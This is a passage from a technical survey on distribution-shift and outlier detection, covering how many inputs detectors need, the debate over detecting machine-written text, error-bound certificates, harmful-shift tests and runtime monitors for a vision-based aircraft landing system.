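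If the two sources are equally likely and we want an error of at most δ, the number of inputs needed grows to about $\ln(1/\delta)/H^2$. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show that this formula can fail when one source is rare. Suppose one batch in a hundred consists of outliers and we want an error of 0.1%. If only outliers can carry the mark, 22 inputs are still enough. If 10% of familiar inputs carry the mark and outliers never do, the detector needs 66, because each unmarked input is only weak evidence of an outlier batch, and together they have to outweigh the rarity of such batches. The formula gives the same estimate for both cases.

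### One outlier in an ordinary stream

A large batch doesn't help detect a single outlier among familiar inputs, because the inputs don't all come from the same source. If the inputs are independent and we know both distributions and the share of outliers, the other inputs give us no information about whether a particular input is an outlier.

Even the easier task of noticing that a batch contains an outlier gets harder as the batch grows. Suppose one of 100 inputs, at an unknown position, comes from N(0.5,1) and the rest come from N(0,1). The outlier raises the average by only 0.005, while the average has a standard deviation of 0.1. The TV between this batch and one drawn entirely from N(0,1) is at most 0.027, compared with 0.197 between single inputs from the two distributions.

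A small, steady share of outliers can be detected with enough inputs. If 1% of a stream comes from N(0.5,1), the best test needs about 380,000 inputs to detect that outliers are present, with combined error rates of 10%. It would not identify which inputs are the outliers.

A sudden change of source is easier to notice. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses a detector that computes a conformal p-value for each new input from all the earlier ones. As long as the source stays the same, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler, like the one in Voráček's method, bets that they are not, and the detector raises an alarm if the gambler's money grows a hundredfold. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the stream runs. But if outliers make up a steady 10% of the stream from the first day, the source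 never changes, so the probability of an alarm is also at most 1%.

### The dispute over machine-written text

Researchers have argued about whether detectors can recognise text written by language models, and the main point of dispute is how batch size affects detection. Here P_in is human writing and P_out is machine writing.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and co-authors combined the AUROC bound with an assumption that more advanced models imitate human text more closely and so reduce TV. Under that assumption, detection gets harder as models improve. Chakraborty and co-authors replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can often examine a longer text, or many posts from one social media account. If the posts are independent, the TV of the whole collection approaches 1 as the number of posts grows, unless human and machine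 text have exactly the same distribution.

These two results are compatible. The pessimistic bound holds for texts of any length, including 100 posts treated as one long text, although a survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), objects that it ignores the length and number of texts. Detection gets easier if the available text grows faster than the difference per text shrinks. If a new model halves $H^2$, a detector needs about twice as many texts. An account with thousands of posts may have enough, but a teacher with one short essay can't get more evidence about it.

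The evidence that better models reduce TV is limited. Sadasivan and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and TV fell as the networks grew. For real text, they divided the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. The estimated TV was lower for the larger models. However, merging tokens can lower TV but not raise it, so apart from sampling error these estimates are only lower bounds, which can fall even if the true TV doesn't.

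A more capable model also doesn't necessarily write more like a person. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) cites an observation that ChatGPT tends to write longer texts than people do for the same prompts. Developers can also increase TV by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Sadasivan and co-authors acknowledge that their bound can then be close to 100%.

The optimistic side has weak points too. Chakraborty and colleagues state that an AUROC of $a$ requires a number of texts of the order of

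$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-a}.$$

This many independent texts are always enough, up to a constant factor, but they aren't always necessary. In the example with the marked outliers, on the order of 1/TV texts are enough.

Their experiments used news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, along with machine-generated versions that continued from the first 50 tokens of each text. They estimated from word-sequence frequencies that the best possible AUROC rises from 58% for single words to 97% for six-word sequences. Part of this rise is probably an artefact. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of 500 passages, so even two collections by human writers would appear to have little in common.

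Tests of actual detectors are better evidence. The AUROC of published detectors rose from around 50% to 90% as the texts became longer. Paraphrasing the machine-generated text reduced performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with length.

In another test, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the passages provided independent evidence and the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the second passage would raise the AUROC only to about 81%. The extra gain may have occurred because the classifier learned better from pairs, or because the training and test pairs shared passages.

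The reply's main weakness is its assumption that a person's posts are independent draws from all human writing. Someone who writes rather like a machine in one post probably does so in the next. Suppose the detector's score follows N(0,1) for human posts and N(0.5,1) for machine posts, and an account's fixed style accounts for a tenth of the variance in both. Averaging many posts removes the other nine tenths but not the variance due to style. TV then never rises above 0.57, and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches at most 47% of machine accounts, no matter how many posts it scores.

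Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a theorem for dependent texts that can be divided into independent groups, such as the topics of a long document. But an account's posts all share a style, so they form a single group, and the theorem gives little reason to expect that seeing more of them would overcome the limit.

Mixed authorship is a further problem, since people edit machine text and some accounts post both human and machine text. Vallinayagam and colleagues study an adversary who can change each source by a TV of up to ε. If ε is at least half the TV between the sources, the adversary can make them identical, and no number of inputs will separate them. For the two bell curves, an ε of 0.1 is enough to make them identical. When ε is less than half the TV, a slight increase in it can greatly increase the number of inputs needed. A test designed for an ε slightly smaller than the actual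 one can fail completely, with false alarm and miss rates that add up to nearly 100% as the batch grows. An ε well below $H^2$ makes little difference.

On balance, the pessimistic argument is convincing for a single short text by a model that imitates people well, while the optimistic argument is convincing for a large collection of mostly unedited text. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* recommends joining short posts by the same author, which improves detection even if the combined text isn't coherent. But the newest generators in either side's experiments date from 2023, so those experiments don't show how much text a detector needs for 2026 models.

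### A bounded miss rate from unlabelled inputs

Unlabelled inputs from actual use can also provide a guarantee about individual inputs. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of biologists who classify freshwater insects automatically. They have a training set containing only known species, and a new sample that also includes insects of other species. They may know roughly what share of the sample these unfamiliar insects make up, and they want to be sure of catching, say, 95% of them.

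The method works with any score. For a threshold $t$, let $A_{in}(t)$ be the share of clean inputs that the detector accepts and $A_{mix}(t)$ the share of unlabelled inputs that it accepts. If a share $\pi$ of the unlabelled inputs are outliers and the detector's miss rate is $M(t)$, then

$$A_{mix}(t) = (1-\pi)\,A_{in}(t) + \pi\,M(t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad M(t) = \frac{A_{mix}(t) - (1-\pi)\,A_{in}(t)}{\pi}.$$

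We can measure both acceptance rates without labelling any outliers. Suppose $\pi$ is 10%, and the detector accepts 90% of clean inputs and 82% of unlabelled ones. Then the miss rate is (0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 10%. The algorithm tries every observed score as a threshold and picks the lowest one whose estimated miss rate is at most a target $q$, because a lower threshold causes fewer false alarms.

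Dividing by $\pi$ magnifies sampling errors. If the true acceptance rate for the unlabelled inputs is 83% instead of 82%, the miss rate is 20% instead of 10%. Liu and colleagues apply the DKW inequality to both acceptance rates and prove that the true miss rate is at most $q + \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if each of the two sets contains more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

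inputs. With $q$, ε and δ all set to 5%, this guarantees a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence.

| Share of outliers in the unlabelled set | Inputs needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |

Users who don't know $\pi$ can use an upper limit $\pi'$ instead if the detector accepts outliers no more often than familiar inputs at every threshold. Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ in the formula then never makes the estimated miss rate too low, but it can make the estimate much too high. With $\pi' = 20\%$, the estimate in the example rises from 10% to 50%, and the algorithm then raises the threshold, which causes more false alarms. In tests on six datasets, overestimating $\pi$ by one percentage point or less raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

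As with recalibration on unlabelled inputs, the data alone can't give an upper limit on $\pi$. Any method for bounding $\pi$, which Liu and colleagues hoped someone would find, has to assume something about what the outliers look like.

The method needed less data in practice than the formula requires. Liu and colleagues tested it on artificial data with nine coordinates. Each outlier had three or four coordinates shifted by three standard deviations. With 10% outliers and 10,000 inputs in each set, the detector missed 2.5% of outliers on average, against a target of 2%. Its false alarm rate was 8.8%, compared with 3.7% for the ideal threshold. The theorem would have required about 860,000 inputs to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved. But with 1% outliers and only 100 inputs, the detector missed 29% of outliers.

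A weak detector can meet the guarantee by flagging more inputs, but the method can't remove the limit set by overlap between the distributions. The false alarm rate is still at least $1 - M - \mathrm{TV}$. On the six datasets, with a target miss rate of 5%, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

Future outliers also have to come from the same source as those in the unlabelled set, although the proportion of outliers may change. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumption is reasonable for an insect survey but not when an adversary can choose new outliers.

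### Refusing to answer instead of spotting outliers

When the main goal is correct answers, a classifier doesn't need to catch every outlier. It can accept unusual inputs that it labels correctly and abstain only where it might be wrong. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that takes labelled training examples from P_in and the unlabelled test inputs. The paper proves that the algorithm has both a low error rate on the test inputs and a low rate of abstaining on inputs from P_in. This holds for test inputs from any source, including an adversary who knows everything about the system.

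The unlabelled inputs are essential, as a simple example shows. Suppose inputs are numbers, labelled "positive" inside some unknown interval and "negative" elsewhere, and all 100,000 training numbers are labelled "negative". A small positive interval could lie in the gap between two neighbouring training numbers, and an adversary could place every test input there. Without access to the test inputs, a classifier has no way to identify that gap. To be safe, it would have to abstain in every gap, which means abstaining on practically every new input.

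A classifier that has seen the test inputs can answer everywhere except in gaps that contain more than 1% of them. There are fewer than 100 such gaps, and with 99% probability no gap holds more than about 0.016% of P_in, so the classifier abstains on at most about 1.6% of new familiar inputs. It can make mistakes only in the gap with the positive interval, and it answers there only if that gap contains at most 1% of the test inputs.

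Goldwasser and colleagues prove their result for every class of rules with finite VC dimension. Their algorithm is efficient if we can efficiently find the rule in the class that best fits a set of labelled examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that abstaining and seeing the test inputs are both necessary when the test inputs are arbitrary.

The basic guarantee assumes that one rule from the class gives the correct label for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. That may be reasonable for blurred photographs of dogs, but a chimpanzee has no correct label among the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The limit on abstaining applies only to inputs from P_in, so the classifier may abstain on every test input if all of them are unfamiliar.

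Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed a related requirement in 2023, called testable learning with distribution shift. Their learner examines the unlabelled test inputs and then either refuses the whole set or returns a classifier. Any classifier it returns must, with high probability, have a low error rate on the test distribution. The learner must also return a classifier when the test inputs come from P_in, since otherwise it could meet the first condition by always refusing. It may either accept or refuse a shifted set that doesn't harm the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues' classifier can instead refuse a few inputs and answer the rest.

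### The cost of not knowing what to look for

The figure of 44 inputs for the two bell curves applies to a detector designed with both curves known. If the detector is designed for outliers from N(0.5,1) but the real ones follow N(−0.5,1), more inputs make detection worse. At a 5% false alarm rate, it flags 1.6% of single outliers but almost no batches of 100, because it flags high averages and these batches have lower averages than familiar ones.

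A detector can test for changes in every direction, but this takes more data when there are many directions. Suppose a familiar input consists of 3,072 independent draws from N(0,1), and outliers follow the same distribution with its centre moved by 0.5. If the direction of the move is known, 44 inputs are again enough. Otherwise, the detector can measure how far the average of the batch lies from the familiar centre. Random variation in all 3,072 coordinates adds to this distance, so the detector needs about 1,100 inputs.

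When P_out has no pattern to exploit, the number of inputs needed can become impractically large. Suppose P_in produces a trillion images equally often and P_out produces only half of them, chosen at random, so TV is 0.5. A detector that knows which half needs only four inputs, since four images from P_in all fall in that half just 6% of the time. Without that knowledge, it can only look for repeated images, which are twice as common in a batch from P_out, and it needs about six million inputs. This number grows with the square root of the number of possible images, so for the $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size it would be around $10^{3699}$.

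A very large batch also reveals changes that don't matter. If the average of the familiar inputs drifts from 0 to 0.05, a batch of 10,000 inputs shows the drift clearly, even if the classifier works as well as before. For this reason, some tests are designed to detect only harmful shifts.

Limited computation can be a barrier even with enough data. Vallinayagam and colleagues cite an earlier result on estimating the centre of a high-dimensional bell curve from data contaminated by an adversary. For broad families of efficient algorithms, the number of samples needed could differ by more than any polynomial factor depending on whether the adversary could only add data or also remove it.

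Cryptography provides the most extreme case. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random key into a long sequence that, as Majumdar explains, no efficient observer can tell from true randomness. Suppose P_in consists of CIFAR-10-sized images made of 24,576 random bits, and P_out consists of images of the same size that the generator makes from random 256-bit keys. The generator can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{24576}$ possible images, so TV is almost exactly 1. A detector with unlimited computing power could try every key and identify an outlier from a single image. But if the generator is secure, every efficient detector does practically no better than chance, even with thousands of images.

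## How much harm can an undetectable shift do?

When two distributions overlap heavily, no detector can reliably tell which one a single input came from. The same overlap also limits how much worse a classifier can do after a shift from one distribution to the other.

Let P and Q be the joint distributions of inputs and their correct labels before and after the shift. The probability of any event, including a classifier error, differs between P and Q by at most their total variation distance (TV). If the inputs shift from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1) and the labeling rule stays the same, TV is 0.197. A classifier that is wrong on 2% of inputs before the shift is therefore wrong on at most 21.7% after it.

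The argument works for any loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1. The average loss is the probability that the loss exceeds $s$, integrated over all $s$ from 0 to 1, and each of these probabilities changes by at most TV:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \int_0^1 \big(Q(\ell>s) - P(\ell>s)\big)\,ds \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The actual change in error is usually much smaller. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that it depends only on how much probability the shift moves into or out of the region where the classifier is wrong. (Their bound, 2TV, is twice as large as necessary.) Moving from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1) raises the error from 2% to 6.0% if the classifier errs on numbers above 2.05, but lowers it to 0.5% if the classifier errs on numbers below −2.05.

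For these two bell curves, 6.0% is also the highest error rate the shift can cause. A detector that flagged exactly the classifier's mistakes would have a false alarm rate of 2%, and by the Neyman–Pearson result, no detector with that rate catches more than 6.0% of the shifted inputs.

### A certificate for any model

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the loss with the Hellinger distance, which depends on the overlap $\rho = \int\sqrt{p\,q}$. For a classifier's error, a short argument gives the same result as their formula. If we record only whether the classifier is right, the overlap can't decrease. An error of $e$ before the shift and $e'$ after it must therefore satisfy

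$$\rho \le \sqrt{e\,e'} + \sqrt{(1-e)(1-e')}.$$

Solving for the largest possible $e'$ gives

$$e' \le \left(\rho\sqrt{e} + \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-e)}\right)^2,$$

provided that $e \le \rho^2$. For the two bell curves, $\rho$ is 0.969.

| Error before the shift | Limit from TV | Limit from ρ | Worst case for the two bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 21.7% | 14.5% | 6.0% |
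| 10% | 29.7% | 29.2% | 21.7% |

The limit from TV can be tighter than the limit from ρ. If 5% of inputs now come from classes the classifier wasn't trained to recognize, and the rest are as before, an initial error of 2% rises to 6.9%. TV is 0.05, which limits the error to 7.0%, while the limit from ρ is 12.9%.

Weber and colleagues assume that the loss has a known maximum and that the user has an independent labelled sample from P. Their method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so they could compute certificates for a large ImageNet classifier and for language models. Each certificate holds with 99% probability. They also randomly changed the mix of classes in CIFAR-10 and in a set of Yelp reviews 100,000 times, sometimes adding unseen classes. The measured losses stayed within the certified limits, usually by a clear margin.

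The user must also supply the distance between P and Q. If only the inputs change, and not how labels depend on them, the user could in principle estimate this distance from unlabelled samples. But Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance for realistic data as largely an open problem. The certificate therefore bounds the error only if the shift is no larger than an assumed size, and the user has to justify that assumption by other means.

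### Changed labels and rare disasters

The distance has to cover inputs and labels together, but a detector receives only inputs. Suppose criminals learn to make fraudulent payments that look exactly like ordinary ones, while the overall mix of payments stays the same. The TV between the old and new inputs is zero, so no detector can distinguish them, yet the bank's fraud classifier may now miss most fraud. The TV between the old and new pairs of payment and label isn't zero, but measuring it requires knowing which payments were fraudulent.

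A bound on the average is also nearly useless for rare disasters. Aviation engineers conventionally require a catastrophic failure to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. If a disaster has a probability of one in a billion per input, a shift with a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.001 can raise that to about one in a thousand.

Testing inputs in batches doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one input in a thousand now carries a mark that no earlier input had, and every marked input causes a disaster. A detector built to recognize the mark must check about 2,300 inputs to have a 90% chance of finding one. The first marked input it finds will still cause a disaster unless the detector can stop the system in time.

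### Shifts hidden from a detector that sees errors

Majumdar gives a different reason why an undetectable shift should do little harm. His result concerns a detector that learns after each input whether the model was right. If the error rate rises from $a$ to $b$, an efficient detector with a small false alarm rate α notices after at most about

$$\frac{c\,\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(b\,\|\,a)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(b\,\|\,a) = b\ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

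inputs on average, where $c$ is a constant. With $c = 1$ and α = 1%, a rise from 2% to 21.7% takes about 13 inputs to detect, and a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 580. Conversely, if such a detector takes very long to notice a shift, the error can't have changed much.

The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the expected error in training never exceeds a fixed limit, and that test inputs are independent draws from one source. The result holds only in the limit as α approaches zero. Majumdar extends it to detectors that use a network's features instead of its errors, but he assumes that they detect every change at least as fast as the detector that uses errors. The fraud example violates this assumption because the features don't change.

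Majumdar uses the idea to train networks so that a detector can't find the shifts in the training data from the networks' features. In one simulation, a robot learned to put a block in a bowl from 300 demonstrations, in which the colours of the table and bowl varied only in their blue and green components. It then coped with much larger changes in blue and green. But hiding the shifts in the training data doesn't ensure that later shifts are harmless. Majumdar notes that a network can ignore blue and green and still fail when the red component changes.

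### Should a monitor look for errors or unfamiliar inputs?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it catches the classifier's errors. They call the inputs that a classifier gets right its "scope", which can include unfamiliar inputs and exclude familiar ones.

One study tested two networks on each of three image datasets, with nine outlier sets per dataset: three of new classes, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three of adversarially altered images. It simulated a perfect outlier detector by using each image's true source. On the sets with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the networks' errors, because it accepted every familiar image they misclassified. It caught an even smaller share on the other sets.

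The share of errors that a perfect outlier detector could catch depends heavily on how common outliers are. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers was right on 93.7% of unaltered test images. If 1% of 10,000 inputs come from new classes, the classifier gets all 100 of these outliers wrong, along with about 624 of the 9,900 familiar images. A perfect outlier detector would catch only 14% of these errors.

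At one level of brightening, the classifier was still right on 80.4% of images, so a detector that treated all of them as outliers would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. Accuracy fell to 55.2% and then 37.9% at the next two levels, with no obvious point at which the images became out-of-distribution.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that ranking them by outlier detection gave a different order than ranking them by error detection. GRAM shows the same mismatch, since it detects outliers well but not a classifier's own mistakes.

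Errors are hard to detect mainly because the monitor usually doesn't have the right answer. Without a label, a confident mistake on a familiar-looking image may look just like a confident correct answer. Labels can also arrive too late. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan, but it can notice an unusual application immediately. Calibrating an unfamiliarity detector requires only familiar inputs, but a guarantee about errors on new kinds of input requires labelled examples of those inputs or an assumption about them.

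Guérin and colleagues make a convincing case for how to score a monitor when labels are available, but they don't provide a better way to recognise errors during use. They say that the two approaches use the same kinds of detector and differ only in how researchers evaluate them.

### Tests that respond only to harm

If labels do arrive, even with a delay, a user can test directly whether a model has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compute an upper confidence limit $U$ on the model's error before deployment. As new labels arrive, they update a lower confidence limit $L_t$ on its average error since deployment. The test raises an alarm when

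$$L_t > U + \text{tolerance},$$

where the user chooses how large an increase is acceptable.

If the error hasn't risen by more than the tolerance, a false alarm requires at least one of the two limits to be wrong. When each limit has a 2.5% chance of failing, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the user checks after every label. The test requires independent inputs and a bounded loss, but the distribution may keep changing.

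In the simulations, the upper limit on the error calculated from 1,000 labelled examples was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. An alarm with a tolerance of five points therefore requires strong evidence that the error has risen by about 7.5 points.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a tolerance of ten points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them didn't consistently cause an alarm, but shifting them sideways or up and down did, although to a person that change looks the least harmful. Another test used CIFAR-10 images with three levels of artificial fog. The model gave a set of possible labels for each image, and the loss measured how often the set left out the right one. Only the densest fog consistently caused an alarm.

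Because the test averages over the whole period since deployment, it can react slowly after a long period of low error. Suppose a model has an error of 2% on its first 10,000 inputs and 20% after that. The average error reaches 7% only after about 3,800 more inputs, on which the model makes roughly 770 mistakes. One remedy is to start a new test at every input and respond to the first alarm. But this guarantees only an average of at least $1/\delta$ inputs before a false alarm, where $\delta$ is the false alarm probability of each test. With $\delta = 5\%$, that is 20 inputs.

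A robot often knows whether it has succeeded without waiting for a person to label anything. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use this to detect shifts that affect the task. They train a robot's control policy with a proved limit $C$ on its average cost in environments like those in training, where cost runs from 0 to 1. If the average cost in $n$ new environments is $\hat C > C$, Hoeffding's inequality implies that familiar environments would produce a cost this high with probability at most

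$$e^{-2n(\hat C - C)^2}.$$

With $C = 0.2$ and an average cost of 0.6 over ten trials, this is 4.1%, so the robot can raise an alarm at the 5% level if the limit $C$ holds and the trials are independent. A harmless change in the wallpaper doesn't make an alarm more likely, because it doesn't affect the cost. But the robot has to fail several times before it has enough evidence, which may be acceptable if failing means dropping an object but not if it means crashing a car.

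Other tests are designed to need fewer labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to control false alarms while detecting harmful shifts sooner. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses only the inputs and raises an alarm when significantly more of them exceed a threshold. A test that never receives labels can't detect a change like the one in the fraud example.

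### A test for models of tabular data

Nguyen and colleagues developed CALD, a label-free test for prior-fitted networks. These networks learn to make predictions by training on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of labelled rows, they predict the labels of further rows without training on that table.

CALD takes a batch of 128 unlabelled rows and a small set of familiar rows with known labels. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to predict the known labels correctly and contradict its earlier predictions on the batch. If the batch resembles the familiar rows, these aims conflict, and the loss on the known labels stays high. If the batch is very different, the network can do both, and the loss falls. CALD repeats the procedure on 50 familiar batches and raises an alarm if the new batch gives a lower loss than about 95% of them.

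Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts with two networks, TabPFN and TabICL. They counted a shift as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which made seven shifts harmful and seven harmless. The table shows the average of their published results for each group. GradOrth is a score based on the network's gradients, and D-MMD is a general test of whether two samples come from different distributions.

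| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Softmax confidence | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |
| D-MMD | 94% | 17% |

On average, CALD with TabICL detected harmful shifts as well as softmax confidence did and raised somewhat fewer unnecessary alarms, but results varied widely between datasets. On bank marketing records, where the shift reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, CALD raised an alarm at least 98% of the time with either network. On census records, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, CALD never raised an alarm, whereas softmax confidence always did.

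Some unnecessary alarms are unavoidable, because the harm depends on where the classifier is wrong, and the features alone don't reveal this. The calibration limits false alarms only when the batch comes from the same source as before, so it doesn't limit alarms on harmless shifts. That limit doesn't strictly apply to the results in the table either, because Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose the learning rate for each dataset. With a fixed learning rate, average detection was similar and false alarms stayed close to the theoretical limit.

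They also prove that a sufficiently extreme shift lowers the loss on average. The proof requires a condition that failed on all ten datasets where they checked it, so experiments, not the theorem, support the detection rates.

### What could count as evidence in aviation

A camera-based aircraft landing system needs a monitor that recognises when its images no longer support a safe landing. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes three things to monitor: the input, the output and the "situation representation". The paper associates input monitoring with the operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for), and output monitoring with uncertainty estimates, integrity checks and detectors that compare several networks.

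The paper interprets the situation representation as the network's internal features. It proposes rejecting a prediction when the features the network is known to rely on are missing, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also considers vision-based landing, but it follows Guérin and colleagues in defining a model's scope by whether its answers are accurate enough.

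Different guarantees could support different parts of a safety case. Some operating conditions, such as altitude and distance from the runway, need only reliable instruments and a range check. For conditions that have to be judged from the image, conformal calibration can show how often the monitor would interrupt a normal landing. Consecutive frames aren't independent, so the calibration should use one score per approach, such as the lowest frame score. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand landings then requires at least 999 recorded approaches.

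An applicant could show that the monitor recognises a particular hazard, such as fog, by testing it on foggy approaches. If it catches all of 3,000 independent approaches, its miss rate for that kind of fog is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Weber and colleagues' bound could support a claim about accuracy in slightly different conditions, but only if the applicant can justify a limit on the size of the shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test would suit a fleet already in service, because navigation records can provide the aircraft's true position after each flight. It could reveal that the system is getting worse, but not in time to correct a landing in progress.

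None of these calculations gives a rate close to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours in conditions that represent future use.
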